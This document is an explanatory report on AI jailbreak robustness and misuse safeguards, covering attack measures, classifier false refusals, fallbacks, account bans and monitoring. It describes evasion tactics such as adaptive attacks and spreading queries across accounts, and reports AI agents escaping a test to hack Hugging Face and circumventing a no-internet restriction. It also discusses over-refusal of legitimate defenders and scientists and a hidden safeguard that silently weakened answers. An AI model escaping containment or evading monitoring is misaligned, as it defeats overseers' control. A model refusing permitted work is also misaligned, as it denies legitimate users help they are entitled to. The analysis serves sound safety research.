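The floor also applies only to attacks of the kind tested. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the model's responses, and such methods did most of the damage in Nasr and colleagues' work. A model's robustness can vary greatly with the kind of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scores robustness from 0 to 100. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against direct jailbreaks and 38 against an adaptive attack, while Gemini 3 scored 95 and 20. Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on both.

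### The chance of success per attempt

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models and runs public attack competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a newer model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons. The last two columns below extend the chemical figures to more attempts, on the assumption that every request is equally hard.

| Model, November 2026 | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, at most after 10 | Chemical, at most after 100 |
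|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

These are upper limits because repeated attempts gain the attacker less when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. At the other extreme, 1.4% of requests might always succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra and the rest never, in which case 100 attempts would achieve no more than one. The true success rate for 100 attempts of the same kind could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, so a one-attempt rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists repeated attempts. An attacker who learns from each response could exceed the upper limit.

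Gray Swan's competition of 16 to 27 November 2026 also shows how much attackers vary. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them got past a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each, so the overall rate doesn't describe either group well.

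### Why hours, dollars and rates do not convert

The three measures define success differently. AISI looks for an attack that works nearly as well as having no safeguards. FAR.AI looks for one that works on three quarters of the requests in a domain. Gray Swan counts each individual success. A model could fail on 3% of attempts and still have no universal jailbreak if its failures are spread across many attacks.

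Each measure also depends on things other than the safeguards. Experts need less time to break a system when someone publishes a useful attack or automates the search, as AISI did in February 2026 with a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's prices include what the developer charges per query, so a developer that halved its charges would halve the cost of a break without changing its safeguards. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Gray Swan's rates depend on who takes part and what they try.

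Converting expert hours into dollars gives misleading comparisons with the cost of random search. An expert can notice what almost worked and build on it, while FAR.AI's random search tries each combination without regard to the others. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, AISI's seven-hour break cost about $700, a twentieth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it could not break, but this does not mean AISI's system was twenty times weaker.

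Researchers and companies have begun to ask for common measures. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Anthropic makes a similar point about the severity of individual jailbreaks and has proposed a framework for describing that severity.

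### Strength in one domain says little about another

Davies gives the example of a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological weapons and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference is almost as large as the 40-fold difference between AISI's two systems. Differences between companies were smaller, with recent models taking from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Companies often build a filter for one kind of misuse, and it doesn't protect against the others. AISI adds that a domain is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses, because the developer can block more without hindering honest users. Progress can also be uneven across domains. The expert's candidates included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the old one in each of the other four domains.

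Some of the models' apparent strength in biology may come from errors in the judging. Timm and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and when people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75%, so the errors cannot have been spread that evenly. In Gray Swan's figures, by contrast, all three of the newer models were slightly weaker on biological requests than on chemical ones.

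### What a high price buys

Whether a break is expensive enough to deter an attack depends on the attacker. A price of $14,000 would put off most people acting alone, but a government or a well-funded group could easily afford it. Later attackers can also reuse the break that the first one paid to find, as with the ring trick in Go.

Attackers can also choose the cheapest model that meets their needs. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 were equally useful to a criminal, the criminal would only have to pay Grok's $58, however much Anthropic spent on defence. Strong safeguards therefore protect the public most when the model can do something dangerous that less protected models cannot. AISI argues that this gives governments and others time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available, and calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is shorter if a company releases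 an equally capable model for anyone to download, because users can remove its safeguards and the company can no longer repair them.

A jailbreak need not last if the model stays on its developer's servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. After a fix, the attacker has to search for a new jailbreak, so staying ahead of the developer can take much more work than breaking the model once. However, a fix can leave similar attacks open, as repairs to KataGo did in the Go experiments. Adam Gleave, who worked on those experiments and now runs FAR.AI, has still become less pessimistic. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he doubted until recently that developers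 could build effective defences against people trying to cause as much harm as possible.

Davies is more cautious. Over two years of testing, AISI's team responded to every improvement in defences with a more sophisticated attack, and Davies expects determined adversaries to do the same.

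## What declining costs honest users

The filters that have made jailbreaks take more time and resources also block some harmless requests. The best filters rarely do this, but harmless requests outnumber attacks by so much that even a filter with a tiny error rate can block many more harmless requests than attacks.

### Many false alarms for each attack

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million queries, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the honest queries. It stops 95 attacks and turns away about 5,000 honest queries, or roughly 53 for each attack stopped. If it wrongly flags 0.38% of honest queries instead, it turns away about 400 for each attack stopped.

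In general, let *b* be the share of all queries that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of honest queries that it wrongly flags. The number of honest queries it turns away per attack stopped is

*f* × (1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

| Honest queries wrongly flagged | Honest queries turned away | Turned away per attack stopped | Chance that a flagged query is an attack |
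|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 400 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 53 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 | 49% |

Catching every attack would only reduce the ratio from 53 to 50, so a developer who wants a better ratio has to reduce *f*. The ratio also depends on *b*, which developers can only estimate because attacks that get past the filter go undetected. If 10,000 of the 10 million queries were attacks, the same filter would turn away about one honest query for every two attacks it stopped.

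Turning away 53 honest queries to stop one attack may still be worthwhile. Under Chow's rule, the filter should refuse a flagged query if answering an attack does more than 53 times as much harm as turning away an honest user. The harm is easily that large for help with a biological weapon, but not for help with writing an insult. However, the 100 attacks may all come from one persistent person, in which case five attempts still succeed and the 5,000 refusals only delay the attacker.

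### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, smaller AI models that separate allowed text from forbidden text. One filters users' prompts and the other filters the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of rules about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. It used Claude to generate many example prompts and answers from these rules, then trained the classifiers on them. To limit false refusals, it also trained them on harmless queries from a contractor.

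An early prototype was very hard to break. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then built a version that refused less and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked, which was not statistically significant.

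In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It estimates that the 339 people who got at least one answer spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions until the last two days, when four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader, itself a Claude model, falsely refused to grade about 1% of submissions to Anthropic's own safety test, and 10% of those for one question.

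### Checking suspicious conversations twice

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's successor to this system. The old classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, which attackers had learned to exploit. The new system judges each answer together with the prompt and refuses only after a second check:

1. A *linear probe*, which is a simple weighted sum, reads the language model's internal activity as the model writes. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe can screen every conversation at almost no cost.
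2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

A high false-alarm rate is acceptable for the probe because an alarm only sends the query to a second classifier for a closer look. In a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which the system processed real queries without affecting what users saw, it flagged 0.05% of them. Out of 10 million queries, it would send 550,000 to the second classifier and refuse 5,000.

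The probe's training also discourages false refusals. One flag cuts off the rest of an answer, so the training heavily penalises confident flags on harmless text. It also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the old one. The 87% comes from comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with an earlier figure of 0.38%, which was an uncertain estimate from a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old system and measured it on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Small differences between these rates mean little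 because they come from different periods, but the new design's clearest advantage over the old one is that it needs less computation.

The 0.05% also counts every query the system flagged, including any real attacks. If attacks are as rare as in the example above, nearly all the flagged queries were harmless.

### Looking for a universal jailbreak

The team tested robustness by offering outsiders up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round, for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer passed if it earned at least half as many marks as the unprotected model's answer. A strategy that passed on at least six of the eight questions counted as a *high-risk vulnerability*.

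| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for four that passed on all eight questions |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for one that passed on all eight |
| Two such classifiers, with the cheaper one screening first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average; none passed on all eight |
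| Final system, with the probe screening first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours; it did not pass on all eight |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on only one discovery. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. The results suggest that the final system is harder to break than the old one, but there are too few to show by how much.

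According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had found none for that version, so their failure to find one for the final system is weak evidence that none exists.

Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had worked on the old classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 then answered hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. The filter therefore burdens attackers as well as honest users, but the gap between the two results suggests that better attacks would reduce accuracy less.

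### Why an average refusal rate can mislead

A false refusal rate of 0.05% is probably negligible for most users. But weapons filters seldom flag requests for poems or holiday plans, so false refusals fall mainly on people whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. If 2% of queries were about biology or chemistry and all the false refusals fell on them, the rate for those queries would be 2.5%, or 1 in 40. A toxicologist who asked 40 such questions a day would be wrongly refused about once a day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

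Refusals also add up over long tasks. If a software agent makes 200 queries in a session and each has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 1 session in 10 will have at least one. Queries in a session tend to be alike, so in practice the flags would cluster in fewer sessions. An agent's user can lose an afternoon's work to a single flag, whereas someone in a conversation would lose one answer.

Standard tests have begun to measure false refusals alongside harmful answers. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index covering dozens of current models. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers.

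The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, and this can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 97%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 93.5 to 89.5. If refusals count three times as much, the first scores higher, 94.3 to 91.8. A hospital and a company that runs an anonymous public chatbot could reasonably prefer different models.

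Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models, which anyone can download, without added safety filters. This matches an attacker's situation, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it could understate how often legitimate requests are refused when a company runs an open-weight model with filters.

The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes grading less controversial but leaves out many of the requests on which honest users and attackers look most alike, so a model could score well and still be of little use to a virologist. The false refusal rates also come from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they would greatly overstate false refusals in ordinary traffic.

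### Refusals during a cyberattack

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent took many thousands of actions over a weekend, and the security team wanted AI help to work out what it had done. To get that help, the team had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

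The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With its help, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would usually take. Running the model themselves also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

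*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, arguing that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that will not refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts. Delangue has an interest in this argument because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak in its cybersecurity safeguards. Within about a month, developers had faced official pressure over a safeguard that was too weak and political criticism of safeguards that were too strict.

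The refusals did not restrain the intruder. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off its usual filters so that the test would measure the models' full ability. A criminal could have got a similar advantage from an open-weight model, while honest users who rely on commercial services still suffer the full effects of refusals.

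Hugging Face had the skills and hardware to run a large model itself. A small company under the same attack might not have had them, and would then have had to do the work by hand. An average refusal rate would barely reflect this difference, because it counts a blocked request during a break-in the same as a blocked homework question.

A more accurate filter would not necessarily have helped. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, point out that defenders have to inspect malware and reproduce attacks, which can look almost identical to attacking without context. Often the difference is who is asking and whether they have authority over the system. If an attacker and a defender send exactly the same text, any filter that sees only the text has to treat them alike. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted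 defenders more access.

### Refusals that an attacker causes

At Hugging Face, the intruder's own commands set off the safeguards and so kept the defenders from using their first-choice tools. The company's account does not suggest that the intruder planned this.

An attacker could also aim for this result, as Chen and colleagues did with barely altered images. A language model that reads emails, web pages or security logs is similarly exposed, because outsiders supply part of what its filter judges. A stricter filter makes forbidden answers harder to get, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the system from working.

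### Handing the request to a weaker model

A system can also respond to a suspicious request without giving its best answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes flagged requests to a weaker model. For biology, that model is the older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it cannot help a malicious user as much. Anthropic calls each such switch a "fallback".

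A false alarm does less harm when the user gets the weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. If that answer is one fifth as bad for an honest user as no answer, the 53 false alarms per attack in the earlier example do as much harm as about 11 refusals. A developer can therefore use a much broader filter than it could if every alarm ended in a refusal.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. It expected to block many harmless queries and accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they would have been using an older model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner.

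The arrangement still annoyed people, and one user joked that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology filter should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In its tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5 much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The filter also deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

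The 85% cut is measured against an original filter that Anthropic had made unusually strict, and the company did not publish the share of harmless biology questions that still trigger a fallback. If the original filter had wrongly diverted 60% of them, for example, an 85% cut would leave 9%, which a biology student would still notice.

A similar problem affects the figures for the next model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity filters intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to search software for vulnerabilities, which the old filters blocked. Users benefit either way, but the reduction does not necessarily mean the filters have become better at telling attackers from defenders.

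Falling back to another model also works less well for agents than for conversations. When the switch interrupts an agent's work, it can harm more than a single answer. On one test of computer use, Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever the safeguards intervened, while on most of its other tests an Opus model completed the task.

### Answering only part of a request

Another option is to help with the safe part of a task and withhold the rest. Fable 5.1 will look for a flaw in a program but will not write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. A programmer repairing the program usually needs to know where the flaw is, but may manage without the exploit. An attacker also gets some help, but has to do the rest with another tool.

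This division suits some professions better than others. Anthropic still sends several kinds of security work to its Opus models, including writing exploits and *penetration testing*, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Fable 5.1 withholds help with much of a penetration tester's job.

A user who gets a partial answer also needs to know that it is partial. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that made the model less effective at helping develop advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the company's technical description of the model, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Users seeking that help would still get an answer, but it would be deliberately weakened.

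Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to get around. They learn from a visible refusal that an attempt failed, which helps them search for one that works, but they learn much less from a quietly weakened answer. But hiding the safeguard also leaves honest users unable to tell what went wrong. Ready, who trains small AI models for a travel app, objects that a user who got bad advice would not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

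Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected 0.03% of developers, which is lower than most of the false-refusal rates above. But any developer working on AI software has to allow for the possibility that an answer was weakened, and may spend time checking answers that weren't. A visible refusal affects only the person who receives it, who can at least try another tool.

Anthropic soon reversed the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the safeguards visible. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

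## Whether the defender can link queries and act between them

An attacker learns something from a refusal. If the system judges every query on its own, it treats the thousandth attempt the same as the first, so the attacker can fail 999 times with no penalty beyond the price of the queries. Many of the experiments described so far allowed this. KataGo's adversaries trained against a frozen copy of the program, and participants in Anthropic's public challenge could set off its filters all week without anyone investigating them.

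A company that runs a model on its own servers can compare queries and act before the next one arrives. Optimists think this can make trial and error hard enough to stop most attackers. Sceptics reply that attackers can spread their queries over accounts that the company cannot connect, and that some attacks need only one answer from the model.

### What each measure takes from the attacker

*Batch-level monitoring* means looking for attacks across many queries together instead of judging each query alone. It stops nothing by itself, but it can show the provider which account to close, whose identity to check or which weakness to repair. These measures restrict different freedoms:

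| Measure | Freedom it restricts | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-level monitoring | Number of attempts, because each failure adds to the evidence | A first attempt, with any input and at any moment |
| Account bans | Number of attempts per account | Everything learned before the ban |
| Rate limits | Number of attempts per hour or day | Free choice of input, and time to wait |
| Delayed answers | Moment, and the number of attempts made one after another | Free choice of input |
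| Identity checks | Input, because only verified users get full answers to the riskiest requests, and number, because a banned person cannot easily return | Whatever unverified users may still ask |
| Rapid repair | Moment, because a known attack works only until the repair | Attacks that the provider has not seen |

Rate limits are the simplest way to slow an attacker between queries. At 100 queries a day per account, a search that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days on one account but one day on 100 accounts. Delaying answers slows even an attacker with many accounts, if each attempt depends on the answer to the last. If a provider held back every suspicious answer for an hour, 1,000 such attempts would take about six weeks.

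The provider could use that hour to examine the request alongside similar ones, much as last look gives a dealer a moment to reject an order. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee depends on this kind of waiting. But honest users whose requests looked suspicious would have to wait too, and few would accept an hour's pause in the middle of a conversation.

### The price of a ban

Suppose a provider closes an account after five flagged queries, and its filter misses 1 attack attempt in 1,000. Each account gives the attacker about five attempts, so one successful attack takes an average of 1,000 attempts and about 200 accounts. At 10 cents a query and $10 an account, bans raise the average cost of a successful attack from $100 to about $2,100.

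If the filter misses 1 attempt in 20, the attacker needs only four or five accounts, and the price rises from $2 to about $46. The increase is roughly 20-fold in both cases, but $46 would deter hardly anyone, so bans can't replace a good filter. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failures would need fewer accounts, because they can use what they learned on a closed account when they open the next one.

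Closing an account only after several flags also protects honest users from a filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of honest queries, and a million honest users each send 1,000 queries a month. Closing accounts at the first flag would wrongly close more than 390,000 accounts a month. Waiting for five flags in a month would reduce that to about 170.

False flags don't fall at random, although those figures were calculated as if they did. The toxicologist in the earlier example, who gets about one false refusal a day, would have five within a week. NASD had a similar problem when it tried to identify day traders by counting their trades.

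### Early detectors for image classifiers

The idea of linking queries is older than today's chatbots. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, studied image classifiers that people can query online but not download. Someone looking for a small change that fools such a classifier typically sends a long series of nearly identical images. Each image may look innocent, but the series does not. Their detector works in four steps:

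1. It keeps a record of each user's recent images.
2. A neural network converts every image into a short code, and images that look alike get similar codes. A slight rotation therefore does little to disguise a repeated image.
3. For each new image, the detector calculates the average distance between its code and the most similar codes on record.
4. If that distance is below a threshold, the provider closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random wait makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query gave the attack away.

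Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order. They measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up before succeeding, assuming each new account requires a fee, a valid phone number or something similar. The detector easily caught the leading attacks of the time. It also worked against attackers who knew about it and disguised their queries.

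*Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival detector, reports that the earlier detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of incoming images without needing to know which account sent them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

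That result did not hold against adaptive attackers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that in 2023 Feng and colleagues got past Blacklight with attacks that adjusted to its rejections. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then got past it even without using the rejections as a guide. They also built a detector that adapts, and it fully withstood the attacks by Feng and colleagues.

Similarity also produces false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that honest queries can be unexpectedly alike, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which may differ by only a few pixels. A chatbot's defender would have the same problem when a class asks about the same homework question. An attacker can also reword a request completely without changing its purpose, so similarity is probably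 a weaker signal for text than for images.

Providers of language models have a better signal, because their filters already judge what each query is about and the flags can accumulate. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* tests an automated attack that was hard to stop one query at a time but raised repeated flags, and it recommends monitoring queries in batches. The accounts used in the test were exempt from the bans that would probably have followed.

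### Repairing a filter after one example

Providers can also use monitoring to learn what to repair. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose in *Rapid Response* that developers concentrate on blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, rather than on finding a filter that resists them all. They note that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

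Their best method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it for other harmful requests, and the developer retrains the filter on these variations together with harmless queries. The retrained filter then screens each prompt before it reaches the main model.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the filter had learned from one example of each kind, new attempts of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions that the filter had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often.

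Most of the improvement came from training the filter on the variations. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the full set of variations. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well against repeats of a known jailbreak but was much weaker against altered versions.

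The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than it did before retraining. A provider whose users ask different things might see more false refusals, because the harmless training queries came from the same public collection of conversations as the test queries.

Peng and colleagues also specified the altered versions themselves, and they leave open whether attackers who know how the repair works could get around it. The failed repairs to KataGo are a reason for caution. The researchers also used models that are now old.

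The method depends on the provider noticing successful jailbreaks. In the experiments, a language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can do the same after an answer has been sent. A real provider could miss some successes, as FAR.AI's automated judge did in biology. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks would help, especially if most people who discover them are well-meaning and use the same techniques as criminals.

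A provider learns nothing from a new jailbreak that an attacker has found but not used. Rapid repair therefore leaves the attacker free to choose when to strike first, but shortens the time for repeating the attack. Suppose a jailbreak yields 20 harmful answers an hour. If the provider blocks it after two hours, the attacker gets 40 answers, compared with 3,360 if the repair takes a week. Faster repair helps a lot if each answer does a little harm, but makes no difference if a single answer can do great damage. Peng and colleagues accept that their approach may be inadequate in the second case.

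### What providers do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company protects its models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI combines training the model to behave as intended, limits on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in.

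After release, OpenAI also investigates misuse that its filters did not stop. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or unauthorised copying of the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI sees being able to gather evidence across several accounts as an advantage of these investigations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors most external use of its models.

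A case from August 2026 illustrates what linking accounts can find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed research institute based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-written social media posts and led to a much larger operation, including a website of copied academic work and an index that ranked countries' "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Almost any filter would treat a request to write one of those posts as harmless. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences, and a published success cannot show how many other campaigns went unnoticed.

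This kind of monitoring is also well suited to detecting attempts to copy a model. In *distillation*, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which usually takes a great many queries. A limit on the number of attempts therefore hinders a copier more than someone who wants one forbidden answer. OpenAI's *Security* page lists the disruption of a coordinated distillation campaign in September 2026.

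Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, users who break or get around the company's rules and safeguards can also lose access or face other penalties.

### Wider access for people who prove who they are

A provider can use an identity check to establish who is asking, which the filters could not identify during the break-in at Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes an earlier OpenAI plan to let only known groups use its latest models for security work.

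OpenAI now runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Both offer strong capabilities only to professionals and researchers the company has vetted. In September 2026 it also announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. OpenAI counts these programmes among its protections against misuse because they let it withhold the strongest help from everyone else.

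Verifying users' professional backgrounds lets a provider apply different rules to different people. A toxicologist who would otherwise lose an account within a week could apply for wider access, and the provider could then treat similar requests from unknown users more strictly. Verification also makes bans more effective, because a banned user who could open a new email account in minutes cannot easily acquire a new professional history.

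The benefit goes mainly to people who can prove a professional role. A student, an independent researcher or a small company in the middle of an attack may lack suitable credentials or the time to apply. Because verified accounts have fewer restrictions, a provider also has to guard against verified users who turn hostile or lose control of their accounts.

Attackers may not need access to a restricted tool if they can build their own. In October 2026, a post on AISI's *Blog* described tests of whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information, and what this would mean for controls on access to such tools.

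### How long detection and repair take

Whether a provider can act between queries depends on how fast it notices an attack and how long the repair takes. Published times are scarce, and the most precise ones come from an incident inside OpenAI that involved no outside attacker. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. 日本時事新聞 gives this timeline:

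- The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes.
- A person began to review it 3 minutes later.
- OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.
- The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It also added two independent barriers against the same kind of escape.

Stopping a model can be much faster than deciding to stop it. OpenAI's control system for research models cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, and the company is trying to remove that delay. In September, the human decision took hours, and the investigation and repair took 11 days.

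An attacker who sent one query a second could send 900 in 15 minutes and 9,000 in two and a half hours. Detection that took either amount of time would therefore interrupt a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries, but not one that needs a few dozen.

Misuse by customers is probably harder to catch this quickly. OpenAI knows what its own training jobs should be doing, and any contact with the internet was a clear sign of trouble. A hostile customer's queries arrive among those of a very large number of customers who have legitimate reasons to ask unusual things. Outsiders also lack a reliable way to report jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, which can add to the delay.

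### Many accounts and resold access

Bans and rate limits work only if the provider can tell that two queries come from the same attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that many detectors assume each account or internet address belongs to one person, and that attackers rarely work together. A group that shares accounts and results violates both assumptions.

If a provider acts against an account after five flags in 30 days, an attacker can collect four flags per account each month without consequences. At that rate, 1,000 failures would take more than 20 years on one account but only a month across 250 accounts. The defence then depends on how much accounts cost and on whether the provider can link them through payment details, shared addresses or similar behaviour.

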